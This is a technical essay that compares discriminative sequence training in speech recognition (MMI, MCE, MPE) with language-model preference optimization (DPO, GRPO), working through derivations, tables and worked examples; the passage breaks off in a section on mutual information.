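# Lessons for Preference Optimization from Discriminative Sequence Training in Speech Recognition

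## From likelihood training to discriminative training in speech and in language models

Discriminative training fits a statistical model so that it scores the right answer above the wrong ones. Speech recognition researchers developed it from the 1980s on, because models fitted to describe recorded speech as well as possible still confused one word with another. Preference optimization, a newer family of methods for language models, takes a model that can already imitate text and trains it further on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse. Both fields therefore train in two stages. The first raises the probability of good examples and ignores the alternatives, and the second takes the alternatives into account. Speech researchers have about forty years of experience with the second stage, while the best-known preference loss, direct preference optimization (DPO), dates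 from 2023.

### How a classical recogniser works

*The Application of Hidden Markov Models in Speech Recognition* (Gales and Young, 2007) describes the speech recogniser design that dominated the field from the 1990s until about 2012. Every 10 milliseconds, the recogniser computes a vector of around 40 numbers that summarises the spectrum of a window of audio about 25 milliseconds long. These windows are called frames, and a three-second sentence yields about 300 of them.

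An acoustic model gives the probability of those frames for any proposed words. It builds words out of phones, the basic sounds of a language. English has about 40, and "bat" is made of three, /b/ /ae/ /t/. Each phone has a hidden Markov model (HMM), a chain of usually three states. At every time step the chain either stays in its current state or moves to the next, with fixed probabilities, and the resulting state generates one frame from its own probability distribution, typically a mixture of bell-shaped Gaussians. *Discriminative Training* (Tang, 2022) gives one path for the word "speech": two frames in the first state of /s/, three in the second, two in the third, then one in each state of /p/, and so on to the end of /ch/. Many paths fit the same word, and the acoustic model adds up their probabilities. Large systems keep separate models of a phone for different neighbouring phones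 and let similar models share states, leaving 1,000 to 10,000 distinct states.

The language model in such a system is modest by present standards. It is an N-gram model: it estimates the probability of each word from the one to three words before it, using counts from a large body of text. Bayes' rule joins the two models. For frames $Y$, the recogniser looks for the word sequence

$$\hat w = \arg\max_w \; p(Y \mid w)\,P(w),$$

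where $p(Y \mid w)$ comes from the acoustic model and $P(w)$ from the language model. Scoring every possible sentence is out of the question, so a search procedure extends partial sentences frame by frame and drops the unlikely ones. It can return the single best sequence or a lattice, a graph that compactly stores many plausible transcripts.

Word error rate (WER) measures the result. A scoring program aligns the output with the correct transcript and counts the substituted, deleted and inserted words:

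$$\text{WER} = 100 \times \frac{\text{substitutions} + \text{deletions} + \text{insertions}}{\text{words in the correct transcript}}.$$

In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example of a 13-word telephone utterance in which a recogniser made six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion, for a word error rate (WER) of 76.9%. WER can exceed 100% because insertions count as errors. Their rough list of good results from 2023 and 2024 ranges from 1.4% on clearly read audiobooks to 25.5% on dinner parties recorded with distant microphones, with 5.8% on telephone calls between strangers.

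### When maximum likelihood is the right criterion

The acoustic model has to get its parameters from somewhere, and the standard answer was maximum likelihood estimation (MLE). Given $R$ recorded utterances $Y^{(r)}$ with correct transcripts $w^{(r)}$, it chooses the parameters $\lambda$ that maximise

$$F_{\text{ML}}(\lambda) = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \log p\big(Y^{(r)} \mid w^{(r)}; \lambda\big).$$

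The likelihood criterion includes only the correct transcript. If a parameter change raises the probability of the recording under the correct words but raises it even more under some wrong ones, the criterion improves even though the recogniser gets worse.

There is nonetheless a good argument for maximum likelihood training. Woodland and Povey, in *Large Scale Discriminative Training for Speech Recognition*, state that if speech really had the statistics that an HMM assumes, and the training set were infinite, the maximum likelihood estimate would be unbiased and have the smallest possible variance. A recogniser that knows the true distribution of sounds and words, and picks the most probable sentence, makes the fewest sentence errors possible. So if the model family contains the true distribution, estimating it as well as possible is enough, and there is no need to look at wrong answers.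 The early theory also favoured likelihood. Nádas (1983), in *A decision theorectic formulation of a training problem in speech recognition*, showed that under certain assumptions it beats conditional maximum likelihood, which maximises the probability of the words given the sound.

Speech recognition violates both parts of the condition. An HMM treats each frame as independent of the others given its state, but adjacent frames, typically 25 milliseconds long and taken 10 milliseconds apart, share more than half their audio. The model also keeps the average spectrum constant within a state, while the spectrum of real speech changes continuously. Training data are also finite, and the largest set Woodland and Povey used contained 265 hours of speech.

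The words "bat" and "bad" show why a wrong model matters. They share a first consonant and a vowel, so only the final consonant tells them apart. But the log-likelihood adds up over frames, so a slightly better description of the vowel counts as much as an equal improvement on the final consonant. This does no harm with a correct model and unlimited data, because training then gets every part right. With a limited model, fitting the vowel better may reduce accuracy on the consonant. If both words use the same vowel model, a criterion that compares the words gains nothing from a better fit to the vowel, because the vowel's score appears on both sides and cancels. Tang describes the choice as whether to devote samples and computation to the whole distribution of the data or to the boundary between the classes.

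Jiang (2010), in *Discriminative training of HMMs for automatic speech recognition*, credits Nádas and colleagues with a 1988 proof that conditional likelihood is superior when the modelling assumptions are wrong. Woodland and Povey claim only that one can construct examples in which it does better. The weaker claim is safer to use here. A wrong model leaves room for improvement, but that alone does not determine how large the improvement will be or whether it will hold on new speech.

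### From isolated words to end-to-end networks

This work produced the maximum mutual information (MMI) criterion, which maximises the posterior probability of the correct transcript. That probability is the score of the correct transcript divided by the summed score of all hypotheses, correct and incorrect. *Maximum mutual information estimation of hidden Markov model parameters for speech recognition* (Bahl, Brown and colleagues, 1986) introduced MMI at IBM, where it produced fewer errors than MLE on a small isolated-word task. In the early 1990s, researchers at Bell Labs added minimum classification error (MCE), which replaces the count of misrecognised sentences with a smooth function that gradient methods can reduce. Both criteria did well on strings of spoken digits.

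Then progress stopped for most of a decade. According to Jiang, neither criterion gave a significant improvement outside small and simple tasks, while likelihood training, which has a fast and stable algorithm, scaled easily to large vocabularies. Part of the obstacle was computation, since the sum over all hypotheses in effect requires recognising the whole training set again in each round of training. The other part was overfitting, which led to what Woodland and Povey report as a widely held belief that discriminative training could improve small models but not the best large ones. This belief was reasonable, because MMI often cut errors sharply on the training set but only a little on new speech. The gap was wider for models with more parameters, and the best likelihood-trained systems had a great many.

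Woodland and Povey tested this around 2000 on telephone conversations. They generated the lattices once and reused them for several rounds of MMI training. The results below are from one test set of 20 conversation sides. The number of Gaussians, the bell-shaped components of the acoustic model, indicates the model's size.

| Training speech | Gaussians per hour of speech | WER after MLE | Best WER after MMI |
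|---|---|---|---|
| 18 hours, larger model | 2,060 | 50.6% | 49.9% |
| 18 hours, smaller model | 1,030 | 51.5% | 49.6% |
| 68 hours | 1,090 | 46.0% | 43.7% |
| 265 hours | 370 | 44.4% | 41.8% |

The results with 18 hours of training speech roughly fit the old belief. The larger model was the better one under MLE, and MMI improved it by only 0.7 points. One round of MMI cut that model's error on its own training data from 24.6% to 16.8%, but its error on the test set fell only from 50.6% to 50.2%. With more speech per parameter, the gains grew to between 1.9 and 2.6 points, and the 265-hour model improved by 2.7 points on a second, larger test set. That model was one of the best large systems, so its gains refute the claim that such systems could not benefit, though four models are too few to separate the effect of more data from that of fewer parameters per hour. Woodland and Povey's system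 won the US government's evaluation of March 2000 by a statistically significant margin, and the MMI models helped most among its many changes. Ten years later, Jiang described discriminative training as the main reason error rates were falling in almost every application. By then researchers had added minimum phone error (MPE) training, which gives a hypothesis partial credit for each phone it gets right.

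When neural networks replaced Gaussians in the acoustic model, researchers kept the existing criteria for sequence training. According to Jurafsky and Martin, networks came close to the older systems on small phone-recognition tasks by 2009 and overtook them by 2012, once graphics processors made many layers practical. The network scored each frame against the states of the HMM, as the Gaussians had. Engineers first trained it by cross-entropy, predicting the correct state for each frame separately, and then applied MMI or a related criterion to whole utterances. *Sequence Training of DNN Acoustic Models With Natural Gradient* (2018) still describes these two phases as the normal procedure, and *GMM-Free Flat Start Sequence-Discriminative DNN Training* (2016) traces the criteria of the second phase back to the Gaussian systems for which researchers devised them.

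Lattice-free MMI was introduced in 2016. *A Distributed Optimisation Framework Combining Natural Gradient with Hessian-Free* (2021) explains that the method replaces the separate lattice for each utterance with a single shared network of phones, which lets a graphics processor work on many utterances in parallel.

End-to-end models replace the separate parts with a single network that maps audio to letters or word pieces, and so directly represents the probability of the text given the sound. The main designs appeared between 2006 and 2016, and OpenAI's Whisper, trained on 680,000 hours of audio, is a well-known example from 2023. The usual loss for end-to-end models is again the negative log-probability of the correct transcript. Minimum word error rate (MWER) training, which uses a list or sample of the model's own outputs, can then serve as the discriminative stage.

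### Preference pairs and DPO

Large language models go through a comparable sequence. A language model $\pi$ generates a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of the response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Pretraining fits the model to an enormous body of text by maximum likelihood. Supervised fine-tuning continues with the same kind of loss on a smaller set of prompts with good responses.

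The parallel with speech is not exact. An HMM can make a recording more probable under the correct words without making it less probable under any others. A language model's probabilities for all possible responses must sum to one, so raising one response always takes probability from the rest, but fine-tuning provides no information about which responses should lose it. Fine-tuning therefore resembles the first stage of training an end-to-end recogniser more than the training of a classical acoustic model.

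*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for going beyond likelihood training. First, text written by people contains errors that a model should know about but not repeat. If half the population holds a misconception, the model should not assert it half the time. Second, people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an excellent one. The training data therefore consists of preference pairs. The fine-tuned model produces two responses to one prompt, and a judge marks one as chosen, $y_c$, and the other as rejected, $y_r$.

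The older way to use such pairs is to train a reward model, a network that assigns each response a score $r(x,y)$. Training assumes the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the probability that a judge prefers $y_c$ depends only on the difference between the two scores. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to maximize the scores of responses it samples, minus a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for moving away from its starting point. The standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs another network to estimate the expected reward. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists several later methods that don't need this extra network, including group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares the reward for each sampled output with the average for its group.

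DPO removes the reward model as well. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: the model that best trades reward against the penalty is the starting model with each response reweighted by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and then normalised. Read backwards, this expresses the reward through the probabilities of the two models, plus a normalising term that sums over every possible response to the prompt. Nobody can compute that sum. But it is the same for both responses in a pair, so it drops out of the difference that the Bradley–Terry model needs. What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

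$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\,\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta(y_c) - \beta\,\Delta(y_r)\big).$$

- $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of prompts with their chosen and rejected responses, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it.
- $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with parameters $\theta$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model and normally the product of supervised fine-tuning.
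- $\Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for a response, or log-ratio for short. It measures how far the probability of that response has moved since training began, and it is zero at the start.
- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.
- $\beta$ sets how much a given movement counts. With a large $\beta$ a small gap between the two log-ratios already satisfies the loss, so the model stays near the reference model.

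At the start of training, both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose, for example, that after some training the log-probability of the chosen response has risen by 2 and that of the rejected one has fallen by 5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the bracket is 0.7 and the loss is about 0.40. The loss would be the same if the chosen response had fallen by 3 and the rejected one by 10, because it depends only on the gap between the two changes. The size of each update also depends on this gap, so pairs that the model still orders wrongly get more weight than pairs it already orders correctly by a wide margin.

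DPO spread quickly because it takes little compute to run. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, names Zephyr-β (October 2023), Llama 3 Instruct and Nemotron 4 340B among the models that used it or a variant. In Lambert's reading of the comparisons, reinforcement learning performs slightly better than DPO, but the choice of algorithm matters much less than the initial model and the data. The method has also been used in speech technology, where *NaturalFlow* (2026) applies the standard DPO loss to simultaneous speech-to-speech translation to avoid disruptive pauses.

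### Competitors, overfitting and credit

In principle, the MMI loss pushes down every wrong answer, but in practice it uses only the most likely ones, which the recogniser supplies. In DPO the sum over all possible answers cancels, but one rejected response then has to represent everything the model should avoid, and that response often comes from an older or different model. The choice of which responses to reject can decide the outcome. *Breaking the Quality–Intelligibility Trade-off in Streaming Target Speaker Extraction* (2026), which studies how to isolate one voice in a mixture, builds three sets of preference pairs from the same candidate outputs, each ranked by a different criterion. The ranking determined whether DPO reached a good compromise between the competing goals or learned to exploit the metric.

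Discriminative training needs a safeguard against damaging the model that likelihood training produced. In Woodland and Povey's experiment with 68 hours of training speech, test error was lowest after two rounds of MMI, at 43.7%, and rose to 44.1% after the third, even though the training criterion was still improving. DPO discourages the model from drifting away from a reference model, and $\beta$ controls how strongly. Even so, Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without the weighting of pairs could make a language model degenerate.

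Neither MMI nor DPO identifies which parts of a sequence are good or bad. MMI treats a transcript with one wrong word out of thirteen as incorrect, whereas WER counts a single error. MPE was an attempt to close that gap. DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in a response and attaches one label to the total. If a rejected answer contains nine sound sentences and a false one, the loss pushes down the probability of all ten, except for any opening words that the chosen answer shares.

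## Theory: the speech criteria and preference losses in one notation

MMI, MPE and DPO all train on an input, a list of candidate outputs and a score for each candidate. Let $x$ be the input, which is a recording in speech recognition and a prompt in preference training. Let $y$ be one candidate output, a transcript or a response, and let $s(y)$ be its log-score. (In the recogniser formulas above, the recording was $Y$ and the transcript $w$.) Exponentiating each score and dividing by the total over the list $L$ gives the posterior probability of a candidate:

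$$P(y) = \frac{e^{s(y)}}{\sum_{y' \in L} e^{s(y')}}.$$

The criteria differ in how they define the score, which candidates they include, and how they use the posterior.

### MMI and the acoustic scale

For a recogniser built from HMMs, the log-score of a transcript is

$$s(y) = \kappa \log p(x \mid y) + \log P_{\text{LM}}(y),$$

where $p(x \mid y)$ is the likelihood from the acoustic model, $P_{\text{LM}}(y)$ is the probability from the language model, and $\kappa$ is the acoustic scale, a number below one. The scale makes up for the false assumption that frames are independent. Suppose two transcripts of a three-second utterance differ by only 0.1 in log-likelihood per frame. Over 300 frames this adds up to 30, so the unscaled model prefers one of them by a factor of about ten trillion, and the other disappears from training. With $\kappa = 0.1$ the factor is about 20, and the weaker transcript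 keeps a posterior of nearly 5%. Povey and Woodland, in *Minimum Phone Error and I-Smoothing for Improved Discriminative Training*, give this as the purpose of the scale: it increases the amount of confusable data. They set it to the inverse of the weight that the recogniser puts on its language model.

MMI maximises the log posterior of the correct transcript $y^*_r$, summed over the training utterances $r$:

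$$F_{\text{MMI}} = \sum_r \log P(y^*_r) = \sum_r \log \frac{p(x_r \mid y^*_r)^{\kappa}\, P_{\text{LM}}(y^*_r)}{\sum_{y \in L_r} p(x_r \mid y)^{\kappa}\, P_{\text{LM}}(y)}.$$

In practice the list $L_r$ contains the paths through a lattice.

To get the gradient for one utterance, write the criterion as $s(y^*) - \log \sum_y e^{s(y)}$ and differentiate with respect to the score of one hypothesis:

$$\frac{\partial F_{\text{MMI}}}{\partial s(y)} = \mathbb{1}[y = y^*] - P(y).$$

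The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is one if the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise. So the score of the correct transcript rises in proportion to one minus its posterior probability, and the score of each competitor falls in proportion to that competitor's posterior.

The acoustic model does not score whole sentences, however. It scores frames, so the gradient has to go one step further. The log-likelihood of HMM state $q$ at frame $t$ enters $s(y)$, with the factor $\kappa$, only if hypothesis $y$ is in that state at that frame. Adding up over the hypotheses gives

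$$\frac{\partial F_{\text{MMI}}}{\partial \log p(x_t \mid q)} = \kappa\,\big(\gamma^{\text{num}}_t(q) - \gamma^{\text{den}}_t(q)\big).$$

The numerator occupancy $\gamma^{\text{num}}_t(q)$ is the probability that the correct transcript is in state $q$ at frame $t$. This probability is one or zero if the recogniser fixes one alignment of words and frames in advance. The denominator occupancy $\gamma^{\text{den}}_t(q)$ is the total posterior of all hypotheses on the list, including the correct one, that are in state $q$ at frame $t$.

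In the earlier example, suppose the correct word, "bat", has posterior 0.7, "bad" has 0.3, and the two share the timing and the states of their first two phones. During the vowel, the numerator is 1 and the denominator is 0.7 + 0.3 = 1, so the gradient is zero. During the last consonant, the state of /t/ has a numerator of 1 and a denominator of 0.7, so its gradient is $+0.3\kappa$, and the gradient for the state of /d/ is $-0.3\kappa$.

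When a neural network supplies the frame scores, the same difference is the gradient at its output layer. *Sequence-discriminative training of deep neural networks*, by Veselý, Ghoshal and colleagues, compares it with the cross-entropy gradient. In the direction of improvement, the cross-entropy gradient is $\mathbb{1}[q = \text{label}]$ minus the network's probability for state $q$ at that frame. Apart from the factor $\kappa$, MMI changes only the second term, replacing the network's probability, which is based on one window of audio, with a posterior that also reflects the pronunciation dictionary, the language model and the rest of the utterance.

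### Minimum classification error and MPE

Minimum classification error (MCE) compares the correct transcript with the sum of all the others:

$$z = \log \frac{e^{s(y^*)}}{\sum_{y \ne y^*} e^{s(y)}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{MCE}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\alpha z}}.$$

The quantity $z$ is positive when the correct transcript outscores its competitors together. The slope $\alpha$ controls how abruptly the loss falls from one to zero as $z$ passes through zero, and with a very large slope the loss simply counts the utterances with negative $z$. With $\alpha = 1$ it equals $1 - P(y^*)$, the probability of a sentence error according to the model. Macherey (2010), in *Discriminative Training and Acoustic Modeling for Automatic Speech Recognition*, derives the criterion from this error probability. Its gradient, again in the direction of improvement, is

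$$P(y^*)\,\big(\mathbb{1}[y = y^*] - P(y)\big),$$

which is the MMI gradient multiplied by the posterior of the correct transcript. An utterance that the model gets hopelessly wrong therefore has almost no influence under MCE, whereas under MMI it has the most. Which behaviour is better depends on whether the label is right.

MPE maximises the expected accuracy of the hypotheses:

$$F_{\text{MPE}} = \sum_r \sum_{y \in L_r} P(y)\,A(y, y^*_r).$$

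The accuracy $A(y, y^*)$ is the number of correct phones in hypothesis $y$ minus the number of inserted phones. State-level minimum Bayes risk (sMBR) uses the same formula but counts the frames in which the hypothesis is in the correct HMM state. As $\kappa$ grows, the posterior concentrates on the best hypothesis, and the expected accuracy becomes the accuracy of the transcript the recogniser would output.

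The gradient needs one fact about the posterior: raising $s(y)$ changes $P(y')$ at the rate $P(y')(\mathbb{1}[y = y'] - P(y))$. Multiplying by $A(y')$ and summing over $y'$ gives

$$\frac{\partial F_{\text{MPE}}}{\partial s(y)} = P(y)\,\big(A(y) - \bar A\big), \qquad \bar A = \sum_{y'} P(y')\,A(y').$$

Training raises the score of a hypothesis that is more accurate than the average and lowers the score of one that is less accurate. For a state $q$ at frame $t$, the gradient is $\kappa\,\gamma^{\text{den}}_t(q)\,(\bar A_t(q) - \bar A)$, where $\bar A_t(q)$ is the average accuracy of the hypotheses that pass through $q$ at frame $t$. Computing this average takes an extra pass over the lattice. Povey and Woodland, who introduced MPE in 2002, added each segment of the lattice to the numerator statistics if its gradient was positive and to the denominator statistics if it was negative, which let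 them reuse the update formulas of MMI.

Macherey fits all these criteria into one template. Take the expected gain $\sum_y P(y)\,G(y, y^*)$ and apply a function $f$ to its logarithm.

| Criterion | Gain $G$ | Function $f$ | Hypotheses in the denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE | 1 for the correct transcript, 0 for others | $z$ | none |
| MMI | 1 for the correct transcript, 0 for others | $z$ | all |
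| MCE | 1 for the correct transcript, 0 for others | $-1/(1+e^{\alpha z})$ | all except the correct one |
| MPE | phone accuracy | $e^{z}$ | all |

Boosted MMI, a variant that gives extra weight to hypotheses with many errors, changes only the denominator posterior.

### DPO is MMI over a list of two

To get from MMI to DPO, change the score and shorten the list. Score each response by the ratio of its probability under the model in training to its probability under the reference model, raised to the power $\beta$:

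$$e^{s(y)} = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s(y) = \beta\,\Delta(y).$$

Put only the chosen response $y_c$ and the rejected response $y_r$ on the list, and let the chosen response take the place of the correct transcript. The MMI criterion for the pair becomes

$$\log P(y_c) = \log \frac{e^{\beta\Delta(y_c)}}{e^{\beta\Delta(y_c)} + e^{\beta\Delta(y_r)}} = \log \sigma\big(\beta\Delta(y_c) - \beta\Delta(y_r)\big).$$

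This is the DPO loss with the opposite sign, and the derivation contains no approximation.

The MMI gradient rule also applies to the preference loss. The gradient on the chosen response's score is $1 - P(y_c)$, which equals $P(y_r)$ on a list of two, and the gradient on the rejected response's score is $-P(y_r)$. Since $s(y) = \beta\,\Delta(y)$ and the reference model is frozen, the gradients on the two log-probabilities are $+\beta P(y_r)$ and $-\beta P(y_r)$. Rafailov and colleagues interpret the factor $P(y_r)$ as a measure of how wrongly the model orders the pair. In speech recognition, this factor is the competitor's denominator posterior. The exponent $\beta$ acts like the acoustic scale, because a small value of either one flattens the posterior and leaves the competitor with non-negligible probability.

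The scores mean different things, though. In speech, the score includes the language model's probability as a prior, so a competitor counts for more if it is a plausible sentence. Its posterior then measures how strong a competitor it is. DPO divides by the reference model's probability for the response, which removes the model's initial probabilities from the score. When training begins, each response therefore has a score of zero and a posterior of one half, and a rejected response that the model would almost never produce gets the same weight as one it produces all the time. The weight of a pair depends on how much each response's probability has changed relative to its starting value, so the response with the higher score can still be the less probable one.

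Recognisers with neural networks do contain a division of this kind. The network outputs the probability of a state given the audio, but the HMM needs a likelihood, so the system divides by that state's overall frequency in the training data. But this prior is a single number per state and doesn't depend on the utterance or the initial model.

The other large difference is the length of the list. *Deep Neural Network Sequence-Discriminative Training*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a lattice for 7.5 seconds of speech with 6,974 nodes and 211,846 arcs. The number of paths through such a lattice is far larger. MMI spreads the downward push over all of these paths according to their posteriors, while DPO applies it to a single response. However, Rafailov and colleagues note that DPO extends to rankings of several answers through the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a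 series of choices of the best remaining item. The first of those choices has the same form as MMI over the longer list.

For a language model, the short list is essential to the loss. If the score is $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ and the list contains every response, the MMI denominator is one, and the criterion reduces to $\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$, the objective of supervised fine-tuning. So "the correct answer divided by the sum of all answers" describes fine-tuning as well as MMI. DPO differs from fine-tuning because a judge picked the competitor and because the score measures change from the reference model.

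### From MPE to GRPO

The MPE gradient has a counterpart in reinforcement learning. Summed over the list, it moves the parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\sum_y P(y)\,\big(A(y) - \bar A\big)\,\nabla_\theta s(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\big[(A(y) - \bar A)\,\nabla_\theta \log P(y)\big].$$

The two sides are equal because $\log P(y)$ and $s(y)$ differ only by the log of the denominator, which is the same for every $y$, and the weights $P(y)(A(y) - \bar A)$ sum to zero. The right-hand side is the policy gradient of REINFORCE (1992), with accuracy as the reward and the mean reward as the baseline. REINFORCE samples an output and changes its log-probability in proportion to its reward. Subtracting a baseline makes the updates less noisy without changing their average. Novosad (2026), in *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap*, also identifies MWER training with REINFORCE, using the negative word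 error rate as the reward, and notes that GRPO has the same structure.

GRPO comes from DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt it samples $G$ outputs $y_1, \dots, y_G$ from $\pi_{\text{old}}$, a recent copy of the model, and obtains a reward $r_i$ for each. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) writes the objective as

$$J_{\text{GRPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\Big)\right],$$

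$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\operatorname{sd}(r)}.$$

- $A_i$ is the advantage of output $i$: its reward minus the group mean $\bar r$, divided by the group's standard deviation $\operatorname{sd}(r)$.
- $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in output $i$.
- $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ of output $i$ under the current model, divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$. It equals one immediately after sampling.
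- $\epsilon$ is a small number that limits how far $\rho_{i,t}$ can usefully move.

Clipping has no effect on GRPO's first update after sampling. Without the divisions by standard deviation and length, that update is $\frac{1}{G}\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$, where $\bar r$ is the group mean. This is the MPE gradient estimated from samples. The posterior $P(y)$ is no longer a factor because sampling already weights outputs by their probability. MPE computes the sum exactly over a fixed lattice, while GRPO estimates it from new outputs drawn from a recent model, which adds sampling noise.

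Clipping is needed because the model changes while training reuses a batch of samples. A token's gradient drops to zero once its probability has risen to $1+\epsilon$ times its starting value if its advantage is positive, or fallen to $1-\epsilon$ times that value if its advantage is negative. Lambert points out that the usual version of GRPO also penalizes moving away from the reference model. MPE, as defined above, has neither clipping nor this penalty.

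Dividing by the standard deviation favours questions on which nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong, as Lambert observes. Take eight sampled answers to a maths problem, with a reward of one for a right answer and zero for a wrong one. If four are right, the advantages are +1 and −1. If only one is right, its advantage is +2.65 and each wrong answer gets −0.38. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the standard deviation and every numerator are zero, and implementations typically skip the prompt, according to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026). *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) notes that, with this division, the estimate of the gradient of expected reward is no longer unbiased.

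Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, worked out what GRPO maximises instead. For right-or-wrong rewards, let $p$ be the probability that a sampled answer is correct. Several popular algorithms follow the gradient of an increasing function of $p$. Plain REINFORCE maximises $p$, averaging the gradient over only the correct samples approximately maximises $\log p$, and GRPO maximises $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ in the limit of large groups. The derivative of the function determines how much weight a prompt receives.

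| Criterion | Function maximised | Weight at $p$ = 0.01 | Weight at $p$ = 0.5 | Weight at $p$ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain REINFORCE; MCE with slope 1 | $p$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct samples only; MMI | $\log p$ | 100 | 2 | 1.01 |
| GRPO | $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ | 10.05 | 2 | 10.05 |

The speech criteria fit into the table if $p$ is the posterior of the correct transcript. MMI then maximizes the logarithm of the success rate, and MCE with slope 1 maximizes the success rate itself. Language-model researchers took up the choice between these two objectives again in 2025.

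Davis and Recht and *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) differ on how much the choice of function matters. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any other function to plain $p$, since a sufficiently expressive model reaches the same optimum with all of them, which is always being right. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* starts from the expansion $\log p = -\sum_{k \ge 1} (1-p)^k / k$, whose first term is $p - 1$, so ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first-order part of the logarithm. Its method, MaxRL, divides by the number of correct samples instead of the total number. MaxRL did better than GRPO on every model and task tested, and was up to 20 times as efficient when a verifier picks a correct answer from many samples. The two positions are compatible because no real training run reaches the common optimum, and the weights determine which prompts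 improve before training stops.

However, the logarithm's weight is hard to match by sampling. With $N$ samples per prompt, the expected weight in the basic version of MaxRL is $(1-(1-p)^N)/p$. For $p = 0.01$ and eight samples, this is 7.7, compared with 100 for the logarithm. *SERA* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) addresses this shortfall on hard prompts by varying the number of samples across prompts. A lattice recogniser avoids the problem because the correct transcript is known in advance, so MMI can raise its probability even if the model would never have sampled it.

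GRPO is also closer to DPO than it looks from its formula. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) shows that with right-or-wrong rewards, the GRPO objective for a prompt is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ times the average score of the correct samples minus the average score of the wrong ones, where $p$ is the current model's success rate on that prompt. GRPO therefore contrasts two groups of responses instead of DPO's single pair, and weights the contrast by a function of $p$ instead of by how far training has already separated the pair.

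### Four hypotheses under five criteria

Suppose that a speaker says "bat" and that the recogniser's list contains four words. "Bat" has a posterior of 0.4 and three correct phones. "Bad" has 0.3 and two, "cat" has 0.2 and two, and "pick" has 0.1 and none. The average accuracy is

$$\bar A = 0.4 \times 3 + 0.3 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 0 = 2.2.$$

MMI gives "bat" $1 - 0.4 = +0.6$ and gives each other word the negative of its posterior. MPE gives "bat" $0.4 \times (3 - 2.2) = +0.32$ and "pick" $0.1 \times (0 - 2.2) = -0.22$. The GRPO values are the MPE values divided by the standard deviation of the reward, 0.87. They assume that the reward is the number of correct phones and that the group is large, and they ignore clipping and length. For DPO, "bat" is the chosen response and "bad" the rejected one, $\beta$ is 0.1, and the model still equals the reference model.

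| Word | MMI | MCE, slope 1 | MPE | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bat (correct) | +0.60 | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.37 | +0.05 |
| bad | −0.30 | −0.12 | −0.06 | −0.07 | −0.05 |
| cat | −0.20 | −0.08 | −0.04 | −0.05 | 0 |
| pick | −0.10 | −0.04 | −0.22 | −0.25 | 0 |

The first four columns are gradients on the log-scores, and the last gives gradients on the log-probabilities. The relative sizes within a column are more informative than their overall scale, which the learning rate can absorb. MMI pushes hardest against "bad", the most probable competitor. MPE pushes only slightly against "bad" and more than three times as hard against "pick", which is only a third as probable but has every phone wrong.

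MPE can even push up a wrong answer. If the posteriors were 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4, the average accuracy would be 1.3, and the MPE gradients would be +0.17 for "bat", +0.21 for "bad", +0.14 for "cat" and −0.52 for "pick". The largest upward push goes to a wrong word, "bad", because its accuracy is well above the average and the model gives it a higher probability than the right word. MMI never pushes up a wrong answer, but a group-based method with graded rewards behaves like MPE, so a response can gain probability just because it is less bad than the other samples.

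The DPO values don't depend on the posteriors. If the model gave "bat" a probability of 0.001 and "bad" 0.9, the first update would still be +0.05 and −0.05. MMI over the same two words, with the model's own log-probabilities as scores, would use ±0.43 in the original case and ±0.999 in this one. DPO's weights change only as training proceeds. Once the chosen response has gained 2 in log-probability and the rejected one has lost 5, the gradients shrink to ±0.033.

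### Two meanings of mutual information

The name MMI comes from information theory. The mutual information between recordings and transcripts is

$$I(X;Y) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log P(y \mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log P(y)\big],$$

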